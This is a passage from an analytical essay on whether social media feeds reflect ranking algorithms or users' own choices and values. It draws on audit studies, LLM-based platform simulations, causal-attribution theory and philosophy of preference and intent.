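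The team also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when somebody's viewing changes. After watching 30 far-right videos, some bots switched to videos from a centrist's history. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after another 30 or 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment further but made no difference to the sidebar.

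This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube leads passive viewers towards the far right, at least since the company changed its system in 2019. It is weaker evidence about where people's preferences come from. Suppose a person's later videos average 0.20 and the bot's average 0.05. The method treats the difference of 0.15 as the person's preference. But the person watched those videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen, perhaps after years of earlier ones. If those recommendations helped to form the person's taste, the method attributes YouTube's influence to the viewer. The experiment on X found an effect of this kind, since people kept following accounts that the ranked feed had shown them.

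Averages can also hide what happens to a selective viewer. If every sidebar lists 29 mild videos and one extreme one, a bot that picks at random will mostly get mild videos, and researchers using such bots would find that the recommender has a moderating effect. A viewer who always picks the extreme video will keep finding more, and might or might not have found those videos by searching. The recommender and the viewer produce that result together.

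Later work has let people, or more realistic simulations of them, make the choices. In the YouTube experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), participants chose up to five videos in a row from sets of four. Some participants got sets in which three of the four videos shared the politics of the one they had just watched, and others got evenly split sets. The difference had only limited effects on their political attitudes, though the experiments covered a single session and did not test the effects of years of use.

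In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on records of real people's behaviour and ran them on short-video feeds. The content narrowed significantly as the agents watched. This need not conflict with the YouTube results, because a feed can narrow from twenty subjects to football and cookery without becoming more partisan.

### The accounts people follow

Apart from the ranking, the most obvious explanation for what a Twitter user sees is their choice of accounts to follow. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, compared the two during the 2022 American midterm elections. They created 20 automated accounts, each of which first followed one Senate candidate and then followed more accounts every day. Twice a day from November 2 to 25, they recorded the top 50 posts in the ranked and time-ordered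 feeds of 18 of these accounts.

The researchers scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Turning the ranking on moved the average score 0.12 to the right. A politically mixed network instead of a left-leaning one moved it 0.69, and a right-leaning network moved it 1.54. They conclude that the choice of accounts has much more influence than the ranking.

That is true of the changes they compared, but those changes differ greatly in size. Swapping a left-leaning network for a right-leaning one means replacing nearly everybody an account follows, which few users do, while turning the ranking on takes one click. The networks also didn't come purely from users' choices, since half of the automated accounts grew by following Twitter's suggestions.

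The results for election rumours are harder to separate by cause, because the ranking's effect depended on the network. The researchers counted the sessions in which an account encountered at least one false, misleading or unconfirmed story about the election.

| Accounts followed | Time-ordered feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2.5% of sessions | 0.4% |
| Mixed | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| Right-leaning | 14.2% | 28.3% |

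For right-leaning networks, the ranking doubled the share of sessions with a rumour. The other two changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Any claim about the ranking's effect on rumours therefore needs to specify which users it covers. With only five right-leaning accounts, the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The pattern is plausible, though, because a ranking can't promote rumours that hardly anyone in the user's network is spreading.

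### Simulated platforms

Nobody can rerun Twitter from its first day without ranking, so some researchers simulate small platforms instead. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built one with 500 users. A language model played each user, whose age, income, religion and party came from an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost and follow one another.

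The users soon sorted themselves into partisan camps. A tenth of them gained 75% to 80% of all followers, and more partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, because people repost what provokes them and reposts determine whom others discover and follow.

However, the basic platform did have a simple ranking. Five of the ten posts in each timeline came from strangers, and the software favoured posts that many users had already reposted. A variant that showed strangers' posts newest first is the fairer test. Influence was much less concentrated there, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The partisan camps remained, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. In this model, the ranking produced much of the inequality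 in influence, while the camps came from whom users chose to follow.

An operator may still be able to change a pattern that arises without ranking. When the simulated platform promoted posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, the link between partisanship and influence weakened substantially, and the camps became slightly less separate. Attention also became a little more concentrated on a few posts.

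Simulated users may not behave like people, and small choices by the researcher can change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated network of 100 users with fixed opinions. When they made neighbours in the starting network slightly more alike, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Changing how much the users remembered made no significant difference. In a separate game, rewriting a character description as a bullet list cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model but barely changed it with another. Larooij and Törnberg did repeat their basic simulation with two other models and saw the same broad patterns, but they averaged only five runs for each version of the platform.

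Simulations are more useful for isolating one change. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) put two news posts into the feeds of thousands of simulated users. The posts drew about 0.23 reactions per user at each step when placed at random, and about 1.62 when placed near the top of the feed. Both versions had the same kinds of users and posts, so the difference came from the order of the feed. The team checked its simulation against a study of real people and found effects in the same direction, but that check covered adding news to a feed, not moving it to the top.

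### Thirty points and two causes

Even perfect experiments would leave a problem that more data can't solve. In an ideal experiment, researchers could run the same platform four times, once with each combination of neutral or engagement-based ranking and mild or quarrelsome users, and measure the share of divisive posts in the feed.

| | Mild users | Quarrelsome users |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ranking | 10% | 20% |
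| Engagement ranking | 12% | 40% |

Engagement ranking alone raises the share only a little, because mild users start few quarrels for it to promote. Quarrelsome users alone raise it more, but without the ranking, most of their quarrels are seen only by people who follow them. Together they raise the share from 10% to 40%, which leaves the question of how much of that 30-point rise is due to the ranking.

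A spokesperson for the company could start with mild users and switch the ranking on first. The share rises from 10% to 12%, then to 40% when the quarrelsome users arrive, so the ranking accounts for 2 points and the users for 28. A critic could bring in the quarrelsome users first. The share then rises from 10% to 20%, and to 40% when the ranking is switched on, so the ranking accounts for 20 points and the users for 10. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers.

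Another approach is to credit each cause only with what it does alone. The ranking then gets 2 points, the users get 10, and the remaining 18 belong to the combination. This describes the table most accurately, but it doesn't divide the 18 points.

The Shapley value does divide them. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, devised it in 1953 to share out what a group of players wins together. It averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could have joined:

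ranking: (2 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11 points

users: (10 + 28) ÷ 2 = 19 points

The method is attractive because the shares add up to the total, a cause that never changes anything gets nothing, and two causes that always contribute equally get equal shares. It is the only formula that has these properties and also meets one further condition about adding separate games together. But in this example it splits the 18 joint points equally, which is a reasonable convention for dividing a bill but doesn't reflect any fact about the platform.

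The shares also depend on how many parties the analyst counts. Suppose the analyst counts posters and readers separately, and quarrelsomeness makes a difference only when both groups have it. The ranking's Shapley share then falls from 11 points to 8, although the four measurements stay the same. If the analyst instead splits the ranking into two parts that work only together, such as the choice of candidate posts and the weights, their combined share is 14 points. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by dividing its users into more groups.

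The rumour figures from 2022 have the same structure. The share of sessions with a rumour was 2.5% for left-leaning networks in time order and 28.3% for right-leaning networks with ranking, a difference of about 26 points. Adding the ranking first, to left-leaning networks, lowers the share by 2 points. Adding it last, to right-leaning networks, raises the share by 14. The Shapley average is a rise of 6 points, which doesn't describe the ranking's effect on either group of accounts.

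### Bricks, mortar and variance

Biologists had this argument about genes and environments decades before recommenders existed. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But when one man only makes mortar and his partner only sets bricks in it, comparing the amounts of the two materials can't show who built more of the wall.

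It makes no sense to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes, so scientists usually ask how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes, using a method called the analysis of variance. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population at the time.

The invented platform shows that the answer can depend entirely on which platforms are compared, even when rankings and users work the same way. If 100 platforms all used engagement ranking, but half had mild users and half had quarrelsome ones, divisive posts would make up 12% of the feed where users were mild and 40% where they were quarrelsome. The users would explain all the variation. If all 100 instead had quarrelsome users, but half used a neutral ranking and half used engagement ranking, the figures would be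 20% and 40%, and the ranking would explain all the variation.

Most large platforms rank by engagement. Because their rankings are so similar, a study that compares these platforms will find that differences between users explain a lot and differences in ranking explain little. The regression on Twitter accounts explained about 26% of the variation in how much visibility they gained or lost. We can't treat that figure as a share of causation, because it too depends on how much each factor varied and would change, for example, in a month when Musk replied to nobody.

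Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation. With 25 platforms in each of the four cells of the table, the share of divisive posts has a standard deviation of about 12 points. If every platform then adopts engagement ranking, they no longer differ in how they rank posts, but the standard deviation rises to 14 points.

One response is to choose a standard mix of users and rankings and calculate the shares for that mix. *Diversity and its causes* (2022), an essay on Lewontin's work, raises the same issue for genes. The mix could be uniform, suit the researcher's interests, or reflect the population as history has left it, and the same genes can give completely different results under each mix. Lewontin wanted scientists to study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of four percentages is a very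 small version of this for users and rankings.

Philosophers don't all accept that dividing causes is hopeless. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, builds on Lewontin's criticism but argues that we can measure the strength of a cause even in a single case, provided we say what we are comparing it with:

strength = outcome with the actual cause − outcome with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions

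By this definition, engagement ranking has a strength of 20 points compared with neutral ranking when users are quarrelsome and 2 points when they are mild. Both figures are right, because the strength depends on how quarrelsome the users are.

### Questions that can be answered

Some attributions don't require separating causes that work together. Lewontin distinguished that task from finding out which of two alternatives is present, as when a doctor asks whether a rare gene is behind a patient's illness. The second kind of question includes whether X's code contained a rule that raised conservative posts and whether staff gave the owner's account an exemption. Each has a yes or no answer, even if the other causes in the system are hard to separate, although outsiders may need internal records to find it.

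When causes interact, the most useful question is what would change if one party acted differently and the others didn't. On the invented platform, 40% of the posts in the feed are now divisive. That share would fall by 20 points if the operator switched to the neutral ranking, or by 28 if the users became mild. Because the causes interact, these figures add up to 48 points, more than the 30-point rise being explained, so they can't be read as shares of it. Either party could undo much of the rise, and the users' ability to do so doesn't reduce the operator's.

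The alternative has to be one that somebody could choose. Northcott describes a farmer who can spend money on better fertiliser or a better breed of plant. With one pair of offers, the fertiliser adds 7.5 units of height and the breed 2.5. With another pair, the fertiliser adds 3 and the breed 5. Telling the farmer that fertiliser is the more important cause in general would therefore not help.

An operator has such a choice whenever it sets a weight. "The users" as a body do not, because they are millions of people who mostly don't know one another. A fair comparison would set a possible change to the ranking beside a possible change in behaviour, such as the effect of a prompt that asks people to reconsider an angry reply. (The operator would have to install the prompt, too.)

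Researchers with access to the platform could test the owner's role in the same way, by hiding Musk's posts and replies from a random group of users and measuring how much the political mix of their feeds changed. They could then do the same with other accounts that have very large followings. If hiding those accounts had a similar effect per follower, the ranking would be treating Musk like other famous users, and his influence would come from his audience. If hiding Musk had a much larger effect per follower, investigators would have a reason to look for special treatment.

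Like other experiments on a small share of feeds, this one would not measure how posters and the model adapt when everybody's feed changes. To measure those slower effects, the operator would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as all users in some cities, and wait months.

The operator is also the only party that can fill in most of the table. It hosts both calm and quarrelsome communities on the same software, and it already tests new rankings on random groups of users. If it reported those results separately for each kind of community, it could show a regulator how much a given ranking change would reduce divisive posts in each.

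## Deciding whether engagement expresses users' own values

Suppose an audit finds that a feed promotes quarrels because users reply to them, and not because the code favours quarrels or anyone at the company has pushed them. This finding would not by itself justify the operator in saying that the feed shows what its users value. People also bite their nails and finish bags of sweets they meant to share, and nobody concludes that they value doing so.

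Behaviour has to meet three conditions before it can support the operator's claim that engagement expresses users' own values. Users would stand by the behaviour on reflection (endorsement), they would want the same thing if the ranking had not influenced them (independence), and the behaviour comes from the people whose values it is supposed to show, rather than from a very active minority of them (representation). If someone watches street fights until two in the morning and regrets it the next day, that viewing fails the endorsement condition, even if no recommender ever encouraged the habit.

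Most of the research is about endorsement. It compares revealed preference, which observers infer from a person's actions, with stated preference, which is what the person says when asked.

### A user who stays too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

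Their model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares whether the visit is worth the time. Each post has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, and when it does, the user moves on to the next post without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post it still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. The average length of a visit is then:

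posts per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first term counts the posts the user wanted, and the second counts those they scrolled through after they had had enough. In an invented example, each wanted post is worth 3 units to the user, and the time spent on any post, wanted or not, would be worth 1 unit elsewhere.

| Version of the feed | *q* | *p* | Wanted posts | Extra posts | Posts per visit | Net value to the user |
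|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

Both redesigns lengthen the average visit from 9 posts to 14, so they would look equally successful in an A/B test that measured time on the platform. But one removes most of what the user got from a visit, while the other more than doubles it.

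If engineers then raise *p* from 0.90 to 0.91, the visit gets a little longer and its net value falls just below zero. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the user now quits altogether, just after engagement peaked. Kleinberg and his co-authors think this explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

The operator in this model wants only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers their wishes from their behaviour. A feed that serves people badly is therefore not proof that anyone put profit first. The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, a philosophical position that the mathematics can't support or refute.

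### Asking people about the posts

A platform needs evidence besides behaviour to tell the two kinds of long visit apart, and the simplest way to get it is to ask users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and her co-authors compared people's ranked and time-ordered Twitter feeds and asked them, for each post, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

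Overall, users rated the ranked posts slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated political posts in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the time-ordered feed, which is about the distance from the middle of a group to its 43rd percentile. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time with the ranked feed. So the ranking was better at keeping people on the feed than at pleasing them, and its political choices seem to have displeased them a little. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the poster's opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the time-ordered feed.

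The natural remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and her co-authors built a third feed this way, from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the user's political opponents. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed.

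Opponents wrote 16% of the political posts that the engagement ranking showed people, compared with 11% in time order. Some users who say they want less hostility evidently mean hostility towards themselves. The result might be different with a larger pool, because only about twenty posts were available for each person and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts also cut hostility without adding more posts from the user's own side, but the researchers chose that rule without users having asked for it.

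Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with to what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with others.

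Twenty of the participants then built a feed for an imaginary person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. These feeds resembled an engagement ranking even less than randomly shuffled feeds did, and they were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers kept only people who had it, those who had reacted to low-quality news but gave it at most one coin.

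Kim's participants kept both sides in the feed, while Milli's users dropped one. The studies had different samples, but they also asked different questions. Milli's users said what they wanted to see, while Kim's participants decided what somebody else ought to see. Many people would give different answers to those two questions, and both answers are stated preferences, so an operator who promises to rank by what users say still has to choose what to ask them.

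Four of the twenty built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did it on purpose, because they were thinking as a company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. *The Missing Link*, an article about institutions that could improve what people read online, describes this as a general limit on what platforms can learn from users, because users can't express a preference for a quality they can't observe, such as whether anyone has checked the facts. A feed can therefore fail to reflect what users value even when they don't act on impulse.

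### Reposts, likes and angry replies

Engagement includes several kinds of behaviour, and some fit people's values much better than others. In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X to complete a questionnaire about 19 basic values. They then measured which values appeared in posts from the accounts these people followed, and which of those posts the ranked feed promoted. They report the match as a correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

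The accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well (0.30), but the ranking slightly favoured posts that went against those values (−0.15). It promoted posts that expressed obedience to rules, social stability and tradition, and demoted posts that expressed care for others. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was just above zero. Participants thought the ranking fitted their values better than it did, so users who say they are happy with the feed may not have noticed the mismatch.

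The researchers then compared people's values with the posts they had acted on.

| Action | Match with values, Democrats | Match with values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X weighted them heavily. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the model learns to predict more replies, and the feed supplies more posts to object to. They have not tested this causally. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since given it some support. He says in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that predicted replies were the largest contributor to ragebait, and that a July 2026 change boosting predicted replies for friends' posts cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

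Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms treat both agreement and anger as a desire for more. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* similarly said that when they looked at material out of worry or disagreement, or to support somebody, the platform sent them more of it.

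It is hard to attribute the ranking entirely to users. They supply the reposts that fit their values and the replies that don't, but staff set the weights that let irritated replies count for more than approving reposts.

### Ranking a feed by stated values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried ranking posts directly by the values they express. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's total score was the sum of its value scores multiplied by their weights. Engagement formulas use the same kind of weighted sum, but with predicted actions instead of values.

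Suppose a user weights caring at 1 and wealth at −0.5. A post about a neighbour's kindness, rated 4 for caring and 0 for wealth, scores 4. A post about a millionaire's charity gala, rated 2 for caring and 6 for wealth, scores −1 and ranks at the bottom.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a values questionnaire and then looked at two unlabelled feeds, both made from posts in their own For You feed. One kept X's ranking, and the other promoted a value that the person had rated highly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They identified it 90% of the time when the value was caring, but only 47% of the time when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

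In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved a single slider recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for all participants. People apparently find it harder to recognise their values in a feed when several values influence it at once.

The researchers also compared the order of posts in the two kinds of feed, using 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of posts appear in the same order in both feeds. It is 1 if the feeds agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The average was 0.06, which means the feeds agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from two random orders.

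Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero tau does show that X's order bore little relation to the one people made with the sliders. But an order based on anything X ignores, such as the number of vowels in a post, would also have a tau near zero, so we can't tell from tau whether X's ranking works against people's values or is just based on something else. X had also already chosen these posts from a far larger pool, and if it chose some of them because they suited the user, their order wouldn't show that. The experiments also measured whether people could recognise a value-ranked feed, not whether they would rather read it.

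### Whether stated values are only talk

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that people describe themselves too favorably. Someone who ticks "equality" and "preservation of nature" on a questionnaire and then watches videos of car crashes for an hour may be describing the person they would like to be, or the one they want the researcher to see. For this reason, economists have long trusted people's choices more than their survey answers.

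The evidence gives this reply some support. In the slider experiment, the weights people chose for their feeds matched their own questionnaire answers only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. That gap can have good reasons, since a nurse who puts caring first in life may want football in the evening. Reposts fit stated values best, but a repost is a public statement, so the match may show only that people present themselves consistently. Likes are a better check because X had hidden them from most other users a few months before the study, and their correlation with stated values was still above 0.2.

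The companies' experience counts against the idea that users' survey answers are only for show. Milli and her co-authors report that, at a workshop, 18 experts with experience of seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in the ranking can make people more likely to return. It would be odd if using answers given only for show had this effect.

Unlike a preference stated for show, an aspiration can be sincere. A man who keeps watching fight videos can still want to read more history, and he may act on that wish by paying for an app that blocks the feed after half an hour, or by pressing "not interested" on clips that he always watches to the end. These are choices too, so anyone who trusts what people do over what they say has to explain why his watching reveals what he wants and his efforts to limit it don't.

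Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) distinguishes desires for things from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that craving not to determine what they do, while the willing addict is glad of the craving. Both may take the drug equally often, so counting doses wouldn't reveal which is which. For the same reason, counting minutes watched can't show whether a viewer is contented or regretful.

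On Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own when they identify with it in this way, which is close to the condition of endorsement. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should determine which desires are the person's own. A second-order desire can also come from outside the person. If three years of using a feed turned an unwilling viewer into a willing one, the viewer would now endorse all the time they spend on it, and the operator could cite a survey showing that endorsement.

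### Preferences the ranking helped to form

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when somebody trims their wants to fit what is available without noticing. A user whose friends' posts stopped appearing two years ago may no longer miss them, and may sincerely say in a survey that they would rather see comedians. Elster suggests that such preferences, unlike those that come from experience, tend to reverse when the missing option returns. An operator could test for this by restoring friends' posts for a few months and asking again.

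Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen have used the idea in much graver cases, such as women who have come to accept severe deprivation as normal. Critics reply that it lets outsiders overrule what people say they want, and that everyone's wants adapt to circumstances. The same danger exists here, because a researcher who dislikes quarrels can always say that people who enjoy them have been conditioned.

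A preference can be a user's own even if a recommender system influenced it. If a feed introduced a woman to birdwatching five years ago and she now gets up at dawn for it, the interest is as much hers as if she had picked it up from an uncle. John Christman has proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if they would not reject it on learning how it came about. The birdwatcher would not mind learning that her interest came from a feed, but another user might reject their taste for angry clips on learning that the system had served them steadily angrier ones because angry people are easier to retain.

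A recommender that learns by trial and error to maximise long-term engagement can change what its users prefer without anyone planning it, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Suppose a viewer watches ten minutes a day when offered cooking and eight when offered politics, but after two weeks of politics is hooked and watches twenty. Over a 30-day month, cooking yields 300 minutes and politics yields 14 × 8 + 16 × 20 = 432, so a system that maximises the monthly total will learn to offer politics. By the end of the month, the viewing records show a clear preference for politics.

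Carroll and his co-authors propose predicting these shifts before a system goes live. Engineers would train a model on past behaviour to learn how preferences change, estimate how a new ranking would change them, and penalise it for shifting them further than rankings the engineers already trust. In simulations, this avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. But somebody has to choose which rankings to trust, which raises the baseline problem again. Some of the best evidence from a real platform that a ranking has a lasting effect on people's choices comes from X, where Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following accounts the ranked feed had led them to.

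Ranking also influences what people post, and Clementson calls it a selection environment for their messages. Suppose 10% of posts are angry, an angry post reaches twice as many people as a calm one, and posters write next month's posts in proportion to what reached people this month. The angry share rises to 18% the next month, then to 31%, 47% and 64%, even though readers' fondness for anger hasn't changed. Real posters have other motives and copy less faithfully, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the change.

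On this view, an experiment that finds no change in readers' opinions over three months does not settle whether the ranking is harmful, since the ranking may be changing what there is to read. This possibility also weakens the argument that users could always look elsewhere. A reader who engages with angry posts in the fourth month, even in a time-ordered feed, is choosing from a supply of posts that the ranking has influenced.

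### Whose behaviour the model learns from

A feed may not reflect even the preferences that people endorse and formed by themselves. Epstein and colleagues logged what 1,023 people did on X for 24 hours, during which the participants viewed posts 31,536 times. All 961 deliberate signals (likes, reposts and replies) on posts whose values the researchers had labelled came from 149 people, about 15% of the sample, though others would no doubt have reacted on another day.

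Suppose one user in ten replies a hundred times a day and the rest reply once. The busy tenth then supplies 92% of the replies, and a model trained on all of them learns mostly about that group. If engineers instead take the same number of examples from each user, as YouTube's did in 2016, that group's share of the examples falls to 10%. Training on every reply has some merit, because heavy users spend the most time with the resulting feed. Engineers who choose between these methods while preparing the training data are deciding whose values should count as the users' values.

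Pooling users' reactions can also promote a topic that no user prefers. On a hypothetical platform with a hundred users, each user likes five posts a day about a hobby that no one else shares and sends one exasperated reply to the day's political row. Each hobby gets five reactions and the row gets a hundred, so a ranking that favours whatever draws the most reactions will show everyone the row, even though each user cares less about it than about their own hobby.

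Personalisation corrects much of this, because the model learns each user's interests. It corrects least for people it has little data on, such as newcomers and those who read without reacting, so their feeds depend more on what other users did. Epstein and colleagues found that the most popular posts on X matched their participants' values less well than the posts those participants had liked or reposted. The popular posts also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

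Following an account is one of the few signals that fit people's values reasonably well, but it has less influence on what they see than it used to. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), only 20% of the posts in the test accounts' For You feeds came from accounts they followed. *The Missing Link* reports that friends and follows account for 17% of content on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. The system chooses the rest by drawing inferences from other people's behaviour as well as the user's own.

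In a lecture reported in Lloyd's *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel calls social media a funhouse mirror. The description fits a feed dominated by a few people and a few kinds of reaction. But even an accurate record of everyone's behaviour would not necessarily reveal a shared value. Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that residents who would all be content in a mixed street can still produce a sharply segregated city that none of them chose, because each moves only to avoid being heavily outnumbered. Similarly, a feed can fill with quarrels when each user loses their temper just once a week.

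### Users who train their feeds

The case for attributing a feed to its users is strongest when they shape it deliberately. Users without proper controls form theories about how the system responds and act on them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people liked posts they didn't much care about so that other posts would appear less often. In Kim and colleagues' survey, the people most satisfied with their feeds also tended to feel in control of them, and one said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content."

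Suppose a woman decides in January that she wants her feed to show woodworking and no politics. She watches joinery videos to the end, mutes forty commentators, presses "not interested" whenever a politician appears and never replies in anger. By June her feed is mostly woodworking. If the feed expresses anyone's values, it expresses hers, because she formed the aim herself, held to it despite the feed's pull and endorses the result. That result also depends on her own actions far more than most feeds depend on their users' actions.

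But her success depended on the operator, because she could use only the buttons that existed and had to guess what they did. A participant in Kim's study complained that such controls are hidden in the settings, and Milli and her co-authors mention research in which users often struggled to get what they wanted even with controls. Woodworking is also easy to ask for, because a model can recognise it. If she had wanted calm, well-sourced arguments about politics, she might have found no sequence of likes and mutes that conveyed that.

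Most people never go to this trouble, and their inaction is hard to interpret. They may be content, or busy, or unaware that the buttons do anything. If the operator treats inaction as consent, it resolves that uncertainty in its own favor.

Users who make the effort to press "not interested" leave a record of their wishes that an auditor can use. The auditor could find users who pressed it on quarrels at least twenty times in a month and count the quarrels in their feeds before and after. Automated accounts with identical histories, half of which press the button, would allow a cleaner comparison. If the quarrels largely disappear, the operator can say with some justification that users who object to them can avoid them. If the quarrels keep coming back, the operator can't describe them as those users' choice.

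## Establishing what the operator intended, foresaw and kept

Quarrels can keep appearing in the feeds of people who object to them without the operator having wanted them there. Suppose staff raise the ranking weight on replies and quarrels spread. They may have raised it to cause quarrels. They may have foreseen the quarrels but raised it for another reason. Or they may not have foreseen the quarrels, but kept the weight after reading about them in a report six months later.

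An auditor can't tell from the feed alone whether the operator intended an effect, foresaw it, or kept it after learning of it. Messages from before the decision can show what staff intended, and dated warnings can show what they foresaw. To learn what they were willing to keep, the auditor needs to know what they did after receiving a report of the effect.

### Means and side effects

The difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it is central to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act with both a good and a harmful effect if the act is permissible in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the harm is not the means to it, and the good is important enough to justify the harm.

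Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill a hundred people who live next door. The other bombs a hundred civilians so that their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. The doctrine may permit the attack on the factory but forbids the attack on the civilians, although the same number of people die.

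A team that weights replies heavily so that friends will talk resembles the pilot who bombs the factory, because its plan would work just as well if nobody quarrelled. But a team that counts on quarrels to bring in replies, and on replies to bring in advertising money, is using the quarrels as a means, even if everyone on the team finds them unpleasant.

This distinction is hard to maintain. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the pilot who bombs civilians could claim to need them only to seem dead until the war is over, which would make their actual deaths a side effect too. An executive could similarly say that the company needs only the comments, and would be just as pleased if recipes provoked them. Most philosophers think this excuse is too easy to make, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

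Each pilot also makes a single decision, whereas staff can change a weight at any time. Once they know that the weight spreads quarrels, keeping it for another month is a decision made with foresight, even if the original choice was innocent. Someone then has to be able to say what good the weight does and why that good justifies the quarrels.

### The chairman who didn't care

In everyday speech, people also use the word "intentionally" for effects that somebody foresaw but wasn't aiming at. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave people in a Manhattan park a short story about a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants the profit. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Of those who read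 this story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

The rest of the 78 participants read the same story with "harm" changed to "help". The chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally. In a second experiment, a lieutenant who cared only about taking a hill sent soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it. 77% said he intentionally put them in the line of fire, and 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. Across both experiments, participants rated the blame deserved by the harmful characters at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise deserved by the helpful ones at 1.4.

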